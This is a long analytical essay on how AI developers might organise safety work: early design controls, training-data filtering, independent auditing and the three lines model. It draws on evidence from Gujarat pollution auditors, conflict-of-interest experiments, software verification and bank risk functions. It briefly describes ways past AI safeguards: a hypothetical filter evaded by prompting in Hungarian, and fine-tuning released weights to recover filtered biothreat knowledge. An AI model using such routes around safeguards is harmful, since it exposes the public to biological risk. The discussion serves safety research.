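Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, argues from engineering practice that safety work should start early. Her field, system safety, began with the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. A product can therefore be dangerous even if its filter works as specified.

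Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), a blogger's account of Leveson's talks, explains that she attributes accidents to design errors and wants the engineering design itself to include controls that eliminate or reduce hazards. If she is right, assurance after the design is finished comes too late to be the main safeguard, because adding a missing control would mean reopening the design.

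A sound safety assessment can also become outdated. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson points out that accidents often follow changes to a system that was safe as designed, because the changes break assumptions in the original hazard analysis. She therefore wants engineers to record those assumptions where their successors can find them. For instance, a developer might judge a model safe on the assumption that it cannot search the web, then later add web search. Someone who works with the engineers every day is more likely to notice that the assumption no longer holds than someone who reviewed the model once.

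Leveson still supports independence. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) draws on the loss of the space shuttle to set out three principles. System safety needs a direct link to decision-makers and influence over them, direct communication with most parts of the organization, and independence "from project management (but not engineering)".

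The project manager is responsible for the budget and the deadline, so a safety engineer paid from that budget will do only as much safety work as the manager wants to buy. But the safety engineer also needs the design engineers' knowledge. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld criticize NASA for housing system safety in its quality assurance organization, which often has low prestige among engineers. This cut safety staff off from mainstream engineering and limited their influence on the design. They still depended on the projects for money, so they were not independent either.

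Leveson regards the separation of system safety from system engineering as a recent mistake. She wrote to Fowler and Pierce that, until recently, system safety "was always part of the system engineering group". In *Safety Engineering*, Fowler and Pierce agree that it belongs there and argue that safety engineering is one viewpoint on systems engineering rather than a special discipline.

Her principle is harder to apply when the same person manages the project and leads the engineering. In the invented biology example, the research lead knew the model best and had a June deadline. A safety engineer on that team could not easily work closely with the lead on engineering while staying independent of the lead's management. The company would have to make someone else responsible for the deadline or stop the lead from deciding the safety engineer's pay and promotions.

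### Filtering dangerous material before training

Whether late safeguards are weaker is partly a technical question, which experiments on training data partly answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then attacked the finished models by training them further on such material, as anyone with a model's weights could do.

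The models that had never seen the material resisted these attacks much longer than models that had learned it and received safeguards afterward. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it.

The invented company would have removed one weakness of its filter by leaving the virology papers out of the training data, because a model that does not know how to grow a pathogen cannot explain it in any language, including Hungarian. The company would still need a late safeguard if it let customers connect the model to a search engine. Excluding the papers has the greatest advantage over late safeguards when attackers can retrain the model, which is easy if the company publishes the weights and much harder if it keeps them secret.

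Data filtering shows the value of early action because a company has to do it before training begins. The experiment compared models rather than departments, so it does not show who should take that action. A safety specialist on the data team could choose what to leave out, the data team could follow a rule from a separate risk team, or an outside assessor could review the data plan before training.

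One reason to involve insiders is that the choice requires close knowledge of the data, since a crude filter would also remove papers that vaccine researchers need. Independent staff should have a role too, because filtering may reduce the company's sales to biologists, while the danger of filtering too little falls on outsiders. A data team whose bonus depends on the model's biology scores also has a reason to filter too little.

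### Separating design and separating review

Conway's law applies to people who design systems. An auditor who compares the records of different releases does not design any of the model, so the model's design will not reflect the auditor's place in the organization. A company can therefore keep its auditors separate and still put the people who design safeguards on the teams that build the model.

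Bolted-on safety becomes a risk when a company moves the design of safeguards into the department that reviews them. A company can easily do this by accident, because the people who know most about safety may all work in that department. The second line is more exposed to this risk than internal audit, because risk specialists often help build the controls they monitor. A separate risk team that writes a safety filter is a design group, so Conway's argument applies fully to it.

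A defender of integration can reply that reviewers do more design work than they think. Conway counts writing specifications and forming recommendations as design. Colfer and Baldwin include tests among the design rules that let separate teams work on one system. Auditors' tests influence what builders make, especially when a product must pass them to ship.

The hypothetical company required its filter to stop 95 out of 100 attempts, so the builders had to make a filter and got no credit for leaving papers out of the training data. Reviewers who come in only at the end, and test only what customers will see, can push a company toward safeguards added after the model is built, even if the reviewers design nothing themselves.

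Better tests would answer much of this objection. The risk team could announce before training that it will switch off the filter and try to draw out the model's knowledge of pathogens, or retrain the model to recover that knowledge. The builders would then have a reason to think about the training data early. The team should announce which dangers it will test for but keep the prompts secret, because otherwise the builders may fix only the model's responses to those prompts.

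Setting such standards makes reviewers slightly less independent, and they do not have to build what they ask for. Conway thinks that people's choices are probably affected in some cases by knowing whether they will have to carry out their own recommendations, but he does not say whether the effect is good or bad. A reviewer who will never have to clean a dataset may demand something impractical, or a necessary change that a builder would have avoided suggesting.

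Announcing tests in advance works for dangers that people already understand. Colfer and Baldwin explain that a rule or standard can handle a well-understood connection between two parts, while a new one calls for more communication. A separate risk team can tell the builders to leave a list of virology papers out of the training data, but it cannot write a rule about an odd behavior that has just appeared in a training run. The engineer who saw the behavior may not realize that it matters for safety.

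## Experiments with auditors and statistics from firms

If the case for independence is right, checkers should report more honestly when the people they check no longer choose or pay them. Economists have tested this prediction in a working audit market, although the auditors measured factory waste rather than AI models. Psychologists and software engineers have run smaller experiments on related questions. For the three lines model itself, the evidence is mostly statistics from banks and other companies, which make it much harder to tell causes from effects.

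### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the court that created this system barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

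Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues showed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards did little good. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently no longer took all the measurements they reported.

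With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
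- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some plants still under the old system for comparison. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges' readings were over the limit 59 percent of the time. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

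| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at a plant under the new system. So the reform worked by changing how firms behaved, not by attracting more honest firms.

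Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

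Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, with plants cleaning up where an honest report was likely to lead to a costly penalty. When a plant exceeded ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

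The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with some rechecking. If auditors earned more but nobody rechecked their work, they could keep the extra money without improving their audits.

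There is weaker evidence about two of the ingredients, accuracy pay and rechecks. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after one of their plants was rechecked, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

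The trial is good evidence for a set of changes that included independence, but weaker evidence for independence alone. Rechecking may have caused much of the effect, and a company can recheck its evaluators' results without moving the evaluators to another department. The trial also changed who appointed and paid the auditors but not who received their reports, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of changing only the reporting line.

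### Bias in people who try to be honest

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied bias that people may not notice in themselves, unlike an auditor's deliberate invention of a reading.

In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the others imagined that a potential investor in the company had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. If the client made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

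The gap is modest, but the auditors had only a weak incentive to favor the client, since it was hypothetical and nobody paid them to please it. They also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

The second experiment tested whether people could set a role aside when they had a reason to. In groups of four, 112 paid volunteers negotiated the sale of a company. The buyer and the seller each had an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote a confidential estimate of what the company was really worth, and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

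The professors' estimate was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but they were actually about $4.2 million lower than the professors' estimate.

The advisers' pay made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some got a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and others depended on the client for future business. With only 56 advisers divided among the three schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But even the advisers on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from bias, were biased.

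In a third experiment, everyone earned a flat fee, and advisers differed in how well they knew their clients. Some never met the client, some sat next to the client without talking, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. Advisers who never met their client leaned toward the client's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance.

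These results seem at first to conflict with the trial in Gujarat, where a package that changed auditors' pay had a large effect. The two can be reconciled if, as Moore and colleagues suggest, deliberate corruption and unconscious bias respond to different influences. An auditor who makes up numbers can stop as soon as somebody might check them, but an adviser who has just argued for a high price may sincerely believe in it and see nothing to correct. The new system in Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, whereas advisers on a flat fee in the laboratory still had a client to serve.

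If this is right, paying safety staff a flat salary will help them put effort into safety, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, but it will not make them impartial about work they have helped to defend. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to remove the conflict of interest. But their first experiment suggests a less drastic remedy, in which it may be enough for a checker to work for someone who wants to hear about problems. The auditors who imagined working for an investor also had a client, but that client wanted to know the truth about the company.

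Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were playing roles and faced no punishment for fraud. Real auditors risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which might offset some of the bias. But Moore and colleagues point out that a lawsuit years from now is less vivid to an auditor than a client in the next room.

### Software teams with separate verifiers

Software companies have long used separate teams for "independent verification and validation". Verification checks whether each stage of the work meets the requirements set by the previous stage, and validation checks the running software against its specification. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, list the three kinds of independence that the relevant engineering standard asks for:

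- **Technical:** the verifiers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial:** they belong to a separate organization, choose what to test and when, and report without pressure from the developers.
- **Financial:** a separate organization controls their budget, so nobody can divert it when the project runs late.

Arthur and Nance strongly advocate independent verification and rely heavily on an experiment that Arthur and colleagues published in 1999. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a technical report on what is apparently the same experiment, describes the design. Two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had independent verifiers. According to Arthur and Nance, that group found errors a full development phase earlier and removed them with half the effort. Its finished software also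 worked correctly more often.

Both groups had the same requirements, which made the comparison fairer than most. But with only two groups, better programmers in the group with verifiers could have produced much the same results, even though the researchers had many errors to compare statistically.

An earlier comparison at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was less encouraging. Page, in *Methodology Evaluation*, reports on two projects to build software for satellite operations, each with a separate team of verifiers who were told to report everything and fix nothing. Page compared them with two similar projects that had started about a year and a half earlier. Requirements errors, such as ambiguous instructions about what the software should do, made up a much smaller share of all errors, with a fall of 84 to 90 percent. The verifiers made less difference elsewhere:

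| | Two earlier projects | Two projects with separate verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Share of all errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Share of all errors found during maintenance and use | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |

Once the software was in use, both projects with verifiers had more errors per line of code than average for this kind of work. Together they cost about 85 percent more than the two earlier projects. The verifiers' work was only 16 to 18 percent of the development effort. Page attributes the rest of the increase partly to the time developers spent dealing with the verifiers, and calls the experiment "a management headache".

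Page still expected separate verification to be worthwhile on larger projects and on software that had to be more reliable. The laboratory was trying it for the first time and made many mistakes. The verifiers also came from another part of the same contractor as the developers, so they lacked the managerial independence that the standard describes. Four projects are too few to separate the verifiers' effect from ordinary differences between projects.

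Together, the two studies suggest that separate verifiers are good at finding unclear requirements, but don't show whether the final product is better. Timing may explain part of the difference in cost between projects. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that verification recovered 20 to 28 percent of its own cost when it started with coding, and 92 to 180 percent when it started with the requirements. These are estimates, but they fit the view that a separate checker should start early.

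NASA combined independence with close contact when it developed the space shuttle's software. It hired verifiers from a separate company but had them work in the same place as the developers, and the two groups communicated both formally and informally (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004). The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) attributes the greatest value of verification to this kind of interaction, because developers get constant feedback from verifiers doing their own technical work. This conclusion rests on the committee's judgment rather than a controlled comparison.

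### Risk functions and losses at banks

The best statistics on the second line come from banks, because many of them have risk departments and investors can observe their losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. They then compared the scores with tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses.

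From 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores went on to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets. Those with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better stock returns during it.

A bank whose managers dislike risk may hire a strong risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the loans would have been just as safe without the officer. A bank's level of risk can also affect the strength of its risk department. Managers who plan to take large risks may keep the department weak, or a bank that has had a scare may strengthen it.

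Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), an earlier version of the same paper, addressed some of this with data on the 74 largest listed companies. It compared each company with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes any difference in caution that stayed constant. It also allowed for past risk to affect later controls, and the result held. These precautions are sensible but cannot rule out every alternative. If a new chief executive arrived in 2004, hired a strong risk officer and sold the riskiest loans, some of the fall in risk from selling the loans would still seem to be due to the officer.

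A combined score also cannot show whether strength or independence mattered more. A large, well-paid risk team that reported to the chief executive might have done as well as a smaller one that reported to the board.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. This comparison is closer to the question that an AI developer faces, but a board that insists on hearing directly from the risk officer is probably more attentive in other ways too, so its bank might have done better with either reporting line.

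Ellul (2015) reviews this kind of research in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* and adds that a strong risk function can limit tail risk if it is compatible with the bank's business model and culture. This condition is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because one can blame any failure on the culture.

### Evidence from other companies

Studies outside banking are smaller or measure something less relevant. Schuett summarizes one of the better-designed studies, a 2020 survey by Carcello and colleagues of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It compared audited and unaudited units of the same company and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk.

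Comparing units within a company controls for many differences between companies. But auditors generally visit the units that worry them most, and an unusually high risk often falls even without an audit. The outcome is also based on managers' perception of risk, and after weeks of interviews and a list of completed improvements, a manager may well feel that the unit is safer, whether or not it is.

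Schuett also cites a 2022 study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, in which companies that followed first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial performance. Reverse causation is a serious problem here, since a profitable company can afford more risk staff. The study also leaves out the third line, internal audit, from which Schuett expects most of the benefit at an AI company. Profit is also a poor measure of safety, since a developer that skipped its safety tests might still do very well financially.

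Other research that Schuett reviews finds that internal audit strengthens companies' internal controls and helps them prevent and detect fraud. This supports having auditors, but it does not show that companies need the other two lines or a particular division of work between them.

### Popularity and effectiveness

Surveys of how many companies use the three lines model have much larger samples than studies of whether it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organization followed the model as the IIA describes it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said they had implemented it, including 96 percent of those at financial institutions.

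Both figures probably overstate how common the model is. The 2015 survey left out people who had never heard of the model, whose organizations are the least likely to use it. Both surveys also covered only auditors, so they missed organizations without internal auditors. Auditors have some reason to say their organization uses the model, since it gives them direct access to the board. And a company can say it has three lines even if its risk team has two people and no access to the raw data.

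Even accurate adoption figures would not show that the model reduces risk, since companies may be following regulators' recommendations or copying competitors. Schuett treats the model's popularity as weak evidence for it. He also treats scandals at companies that used it as weak evidence against it, because those companies may have implemented it badly.

The research lacks a comparison of harm or serious losses between similar companies with and without the whole model. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of this kind in 2022 and found none. He tentatively suggests that this is because researchers can't run randomized trials of how companies organize themselves, companies implement the model in too many different ways to compare, and practitioners care mostly about financial results.

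The first explanation is only partly right, because the trial in Gujarat randomized how auditors were appointed, paid and checked. The trial was possible because a regulator had authority over hundreds of plants and the researchers changed one function rather than the whole organization. The second explanation is a bigger problem for defenders of the model, because if "three lines" can describe almost any arrangement, a company can learn little about what to copy from another company's good results.

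Schuett suggests that AI companies should focus more on how to implement the model effectively than on whether it is effective in general. That is reasonable for a company that has already decided to use it, but finding out which versions work takes the same kind of evidence as finding out whether the model works in general.

### How far the results carry to an AI developer

The trial in Gujarat is the strongest evidence that auditors report differently when the firms they audit lose control over them. It applies most directly to outside evaluators, because AI developers usually choose and pay them, as the plants chose and paid their auditors under the old system. A developer could also try something similar internally by having the board's risk committee assign evaluators to models from a common pool, pay them from its own budget and have other evaluators repeat some of their tests.

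Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, so a wide disagreement probably meant that somebody had made a mistake or lied. But two honest evaluators of an AI model can disagree because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. If the company paid evaluators for matching the recheck, they would have a reason to run the tests they expected the rechecker to run. In the invented biology example, two evaluators who both tested the filter only in English would have matched perfectly. Paying for accuracy is safer for narrow questions, such as whether the filter stops 97 of a fixed set of 100 attempts.

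Randomly reassigning evaluators every year may also change them too often. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors, such as financial auditors, need time to learn a client's affairs. An evaluator who frequently had to learn a new developer's systems might be impartial but miss a great deal.

The dirtiest plants cut their emissions because the regulator was already willing to punish them. Any safety function likewise depends on someone acting on its findings. If an AI developer makes its evaluators independent but releases every model regardless of what they find, it should expect their reports to become more honest without its models becoming safer.

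Moore and colleagues' experiments should carry over reasonably well to AI companies, because they concern how people think more than how an industry works. A risk specialist might help engineers prepare the case for a release and then have to give a candid opinion of it. The IIA's model allows one person to do both, but the experiments suggest that this person's honest opinion would already favor release, so someone who did not help prepare the case should give the opinion.

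The experiments are less informative about daily contact between safety staff and engineers. A few minutes of conversation between strangers made no clear difference to advisers' bias, but a year of daily contact with engineers could affect evaluators differently. They may become more sympathetic to the engineers, and they may also learn things that make their judgments more accurate. The experiments were not designed to measure such a gain in accuracy.

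The software studies cover the work most similar to AI development. Their clearest result is that separate verifiers catch unclear requirements, which suggests that independent staff could help before training begins. For example, a verifier might have asked which languages the company meant when it required the filter to stop 95 out of 100 attempts. But programmers write ordinary software to a specification, while much of what an AI model can do comes from its training and is not in any specification. Verifiers who mainly compare a product with its requirements will not find abilities that the requirements don't mention.

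The bank statistics are the least applicable to AI companies, although they come closest to testing the second line of defense. They measure losses to the bank and its shareholders, but an AI accident could harm millions of people without bankrupting the developer. The analysis also can't be repeated for frontier developers. Researchers can adjust for size and profitability with 74 banks, but there are only six or seven developers, so one unusual company could decide the result.

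A developer could instead run an experiment on itself. Companies release too few major models for a trial that compares whole releases, but each release involves many separate tests. Before each release, the company could pick one in five of those tests at random, have a separate team repeat them without warning, and record how often the first team's results were too favorable. It could then change who sets the first team's pay, or whom that team reports to, and see whether such results become less common. This trial would measure how honestly and carefully people run the tests they have chosen, but it would not detect dangers that neither team thought to test for.

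## Interviews and observation inside companies

The bank statistics link strong risk departments to smaller losses, but they don't record what happens when a risk manager asks a trader for a file. Researchers have learned more about such exchanges by interviewing the people involved and sometimes by working beside them. They mainly studied banks and insurers in Britain, many of which have used the three lines model long enough to develop habits.

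*The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015) draws on 61 interviews, 15 of them with non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board but do not help run it. Zhivitskaya also spent 17 weeks inside an investment bank and an insurer, where she helped prepare papers for their boards. *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations* (Power, Ashby and Palermo) reports on 18 months of research, including meetings with more than 60 people, mostly senior risk managers, from 16 organizations. *Blurred lines* (Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor) summarizes 19 interviews, nine with people in the first line and ten with people in the second.

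Interviews and observation are good for showing how an arrangement works or breaks down, but they can't show how often, because the researchers talked to people at firms willing to let them in. Zhivitskaya says her sample is too small to judge what works. Power and colleagues approached most firms through the risk department, so their account of the first line comes largely from people in the second. A manager's statement that relations with the traders have improved also doesn't show that the bank loses less money as a result.

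### Managing or overseeing

In the model, the second line both supports and challenges the first. One risk manager asked Power and colleagues whether she was supposed to be the policeman, the friend or the critic. Zhivitskaya found more disagreement about the second line than about the other two. Some people thought risk managers should help decide on each large transaction, and others thought they should stand back and check, much as auditors do. She concluded that managing and overseeing lie on a spectrum, with business units near one end, auditors at the other and risk managers in between.

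The two firms Zhivitskaya observed gave their risk staff different roles. At the insurer, risk staff at headquarters wrote policies and checked whether the business units followed them. A manager there compared the job to marking homework. His team told a unit what to improve, then decided whether to accept a note in the minutes or make the unit come back with corrections. The investment bank wanted its risk managers to work as the traders' partners. A senior risk executive there said that when the bank dropped a deal, it was usually because the two sides had gradually agreed to, and seldom because the risk department had forbidden it.

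The bank's approach sounds more pleasant and may well produce better decisions. But a refusal that emerges from weeks of conversation leaves few records, so an auditor a year later would find it hard to tell whether the risk managers had objected to a deal or accepted it.

None of the front-line employees Zhivitskaya talked to called themselves "the first line", and many did not know what the phrase meant. Soin and colleagues heard something similar. Front-line staff were already managing risks before the model was introduced, and for many only the label was new. Not knowing the label is harmless if they keep managing the risks. But the model makes them responsible for those risks, and one director warned Zhivitskaya that it must not take that responsibility away from the business. An engineer who has never heard of the first line could easily assume from the risk department's name that the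 department is responsible for risks.

The firms also had to decide how to classify risk managers when setting their pay. At the insurer, bonuses in the first and second lines depended partly on the company's results, which often determined half the total. Internal auditors' bonuses depended only on their own performance, so that they would not lose money by uncovering something that hurt the results. A new chief risk officer, together with the personnel department, moved the risk managers onto the auditors' scheme. The manager who had talked about homework disliked the change. He thought his challenges helped the company earn a better return and that his bonus should reflect this.

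His argument is reasonable where the company itself bears the losses, but weaker for AI evaluators, whose tests mostly protect outsiders. The auditors' scheme suits evaluators better, though a bonus for personal performance protects their independence only to the extent that the person rating them is independent.

### What the second line gets to see

Front-line staff and risk managers both told Soin and colleagues about gaps in knowledge and power between them. The front line knew more about the business, and it had extra influence because people saw its members as the "revenue-generating people". But in many cases the risk managers' views carried equal weight, and ignoring them had consequences.

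The insurer's manager, who had worked at several large financial firms, gave Zhivitskaya a blunter account. The surest way for the three lines to fail, he said, was for the first line to keep its files and mouths closed and show the risk department only what it saw fit. He expected this under any of three conditions:

- The head of the business has much more power than the head of risk.
- The leaders of the risk department don't notice that they see only what the business chooses to show them.
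- The business sees no point in the department's requests, and has no time or staff to answer them all.

A stronger reporting line would help with the first condition. It would do little about the second, which requires suspicion and technical knowledge, and it might make the third worse by encouraging the risk department to ask for more information. At another insurer, Power and colleagues found business staff who already considered the risk department's demands for information excessive and useless to them.

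The manager worked in the second line and was explaining why the first line might be to blame, and Zhivitskaya relies on him for several of her most vivid points. Still, his explanation fits the formal position of risk managers. Zhivitskaya notes that internal auditors have something like a search warrant for the whole company, whereas risk managers need the first line to trust them and make time for them. The three lines model doesn't prevent a company from giving its risk managers the same power as its auditors.

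People may also stop volunteering information they haven't written down. Power and colleagues suggest that local staff report less to the center if it doesn't respond properly to their reports. Managers may keep quiet if they expect to be punished for raising a problem. So a safety team that wants early warnings has to act visibly on the ones it receives, and probably has to avoid punishing the people who send them.

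### What reaches the board

Zhivitskaya estimates that, in both firms, more than half of the risk information sent to the board's risk committee was a filtered version of papers for lower committees. She once received a detailed report on operational incidents and joined a group that picked out the more serious ones for the executives. The risk committee later received only a count of incidents by type and confirmation that the company was within its limits.

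The two firms had different ways of choosing which risks to report to their directors. At the bank, senior people had fixed the procedure in advance, and junior analysts carried it out without having to think much. At the insurer, all five members of a team discussed which risks to raise, regardless of rank, and the head of risk and the chief risk officer then added or removed items. People in neighboring offices there disagreed about who decided what the directors would see. One team member called the selection quite subjective, while the deputy chief risk officer said that the team only drafted the papers, which then went through weeks of review.

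Filtering the information a board sees can mislead it even when every number is correct. One investment bank lost very large sums on American mortgage securities in the financial crisis. Its board had seen figures for the bank's potential losses after subtracting hedges (trades meant to offset losses), but the hedges worked only if prices fell modestly. An outside law firm that the board hired to review the losses found that the figures before hedging would have been more useful. The builders' test result for the invented company's biology filter could mislead a board in the same way.

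None of the directors told Zhivitskaya that anyone had denied them information, though she points out that they might not have known. They complained more about getting too much. Some asked for long reports to protect themselves against criticism from regulators, then worried that regulators would assume they had read every page. One said that people who say they don't want detail always ask for more once they stop getting it. Several preferred short regular reports with an occasional thorough study of one subject.

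That would help directors understand what they are told, but not find out whether it is true. Zhivitskaya argues that a board without another source of information cannot tell when a figure is wrong. An external auditor checks the accounts that go to the audit committee, but nobody did the equivalent for the risk committee. Directors made do by talking to regulators, auditors and consultants, and attending conferences.

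This weakens the argument that a direct reporting line will keep a board informed, because the line helps less if the same few people edit everything sent through it. A board could ask for the risk team's findings in the team's own words and a sample of the raw results, and have an outside evaluator check some of them.

### Risk staff among the traders

Companies that want risk managers to know more can move them closer to the business. The investment bank that Zhivitskaya observed put some of its risk managers on the trading floors and kept others in a central department. The central staff were supposed to spend part of every week with the traders. Nobody had objected to the idea, but they had other work to do, and most said they did not always have time. An AI developer that asks its evaluators to "stay close to the research teams" without reducing their other duties should expect the same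 problem.

Power and colleagues describe a more formal arrangement. The chief risk officer of one insurer planned to place a risk officer in each division's management team and keep those officers independent through a strong secondary reporting line to the center. Another insurer wanted to place risk specialists in businesses with looser controls, such as companies it had recently bought. This provides close contact where it seems to be needed most and is cheaper than embedding someone in every business.

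The people Power and colleagues met worried that a risk manager who was too friendly with the business could be captured by it and end up "in bed with the business", while challenging it too aggressively would alienate it. Zhivitskaya adds that someone absorbed in a unit's daily work may come to see small breaches as normal. These fears are reasonable, but neither study measured how often embedded staff were lenient with their colleagues.

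One episode at a global firm shows why distance from the business might matter. The firm sold insurance products that guaranteed customers a return linked to the stock market. Local managers and their own risk managers were satisfied with the balance of risk and return, but the board's risk committee thought that hedging the guarantees would either leave some risk uncovered or cost too much. It recommended limits on sales, which the board approved.

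Zhivitskaya does not report whether the local risk managers or the committee turned out to be right. The local managers may have been captured, but they may instead have understood the product better than the committee did, or looked only at their own market while the committee looked at the whole group. The committee also had its own reason to be cautious, because regulators had expressed concern about this kind of risk. The episode shows that people close to a product and people far from it can reach different conclusions from similar information, so a company that listened only to its embedded staff would miss some disagreements.

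Many financial firms have made embedding permanent by giving the first line its own control staff. Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017), in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found firms that divided the first line into 1a and 1b. Typically, 1a runs the business and 1b consists of control specialists who work alongside it. A survey by the consultancy Baringa (2020) found that almost 70 percent of firms had a first-line team for operational risk, though the teams' duties varied considerably.

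Mabwe and colleagues found no common understanding of the three lines among British institutions, and blame this for duplicated roles and gaps in coverage. Both problems can easily occur together, because two teams may run the same obvious tests and each leave the rest to the other. Mabwe and colleagues propose defining the lines by roles and functions to make responsibilities clearer. For an AI developer, that would mean a written list of who runs which tests.

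Consultants and bankers disagree about adding intermediate lines to the model. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2015) treats a team's claim to play "more of a line 1 B role" as a sign that the company is deceiving itself about its three lines. *The three lines of defence*, a trade press article, reports that many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, revised the model by adding intermediate lines or by assigning people according to what they do. Dealers interviewed for the article said that putting risk controllers in the first line had been expensive and had left it top-heavy.

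Too much contact between risk managers and the business can also cause problems even when the risk managers keep their independence. In LSE's later account of the research by Power and colleagues, Palermo recalls a senior manager advising that the way to avoid a decision is to keep holding meetings until people forget what they were supposed to decide. By then nobody is accountable for the outcome. None of the organizations in the original study tried to measure how much contact their risk managers had with the business, so they could not have known whether it was too little or too much.

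### How risk managers gain a hearing

A risk manager who knows about a danger still has to persuade someone to act on it. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. They identify two practices the risk managers used in dealing with decision-makers: building and maintaining personal connections, and what they call toolmaking, which meant adopting, using and reworking tools.

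Toolmaking matters because executives have limited time and many experts to listen to. A tool that they consult before every decision gives its makers some influence even when they are absent. At an AI developer, the risk team might design a one-page form showing which dangers the company has tested for, who wrote the tests and what nobody has tried yet. If the chief executive gets used to asking for the form before each release, the team will gain more influence than it would from another paragraph in the policy.

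Power and colleagues saw two ways of gaining influence. Some risk managers, whom they call partnership builders, worked on their own relationships with the business and learned to talk in its terms. Others, the partnering overseers, tried to change the business through training and by raising general awareness. One risk manager, who had two hours with the top executives every month, canceled a session to keep their trust because nothing seemed urgent enough. At one bank, people stressed that the chief risk officer had no "divine" right to sit on the big committees and had to earn a place by contributing.

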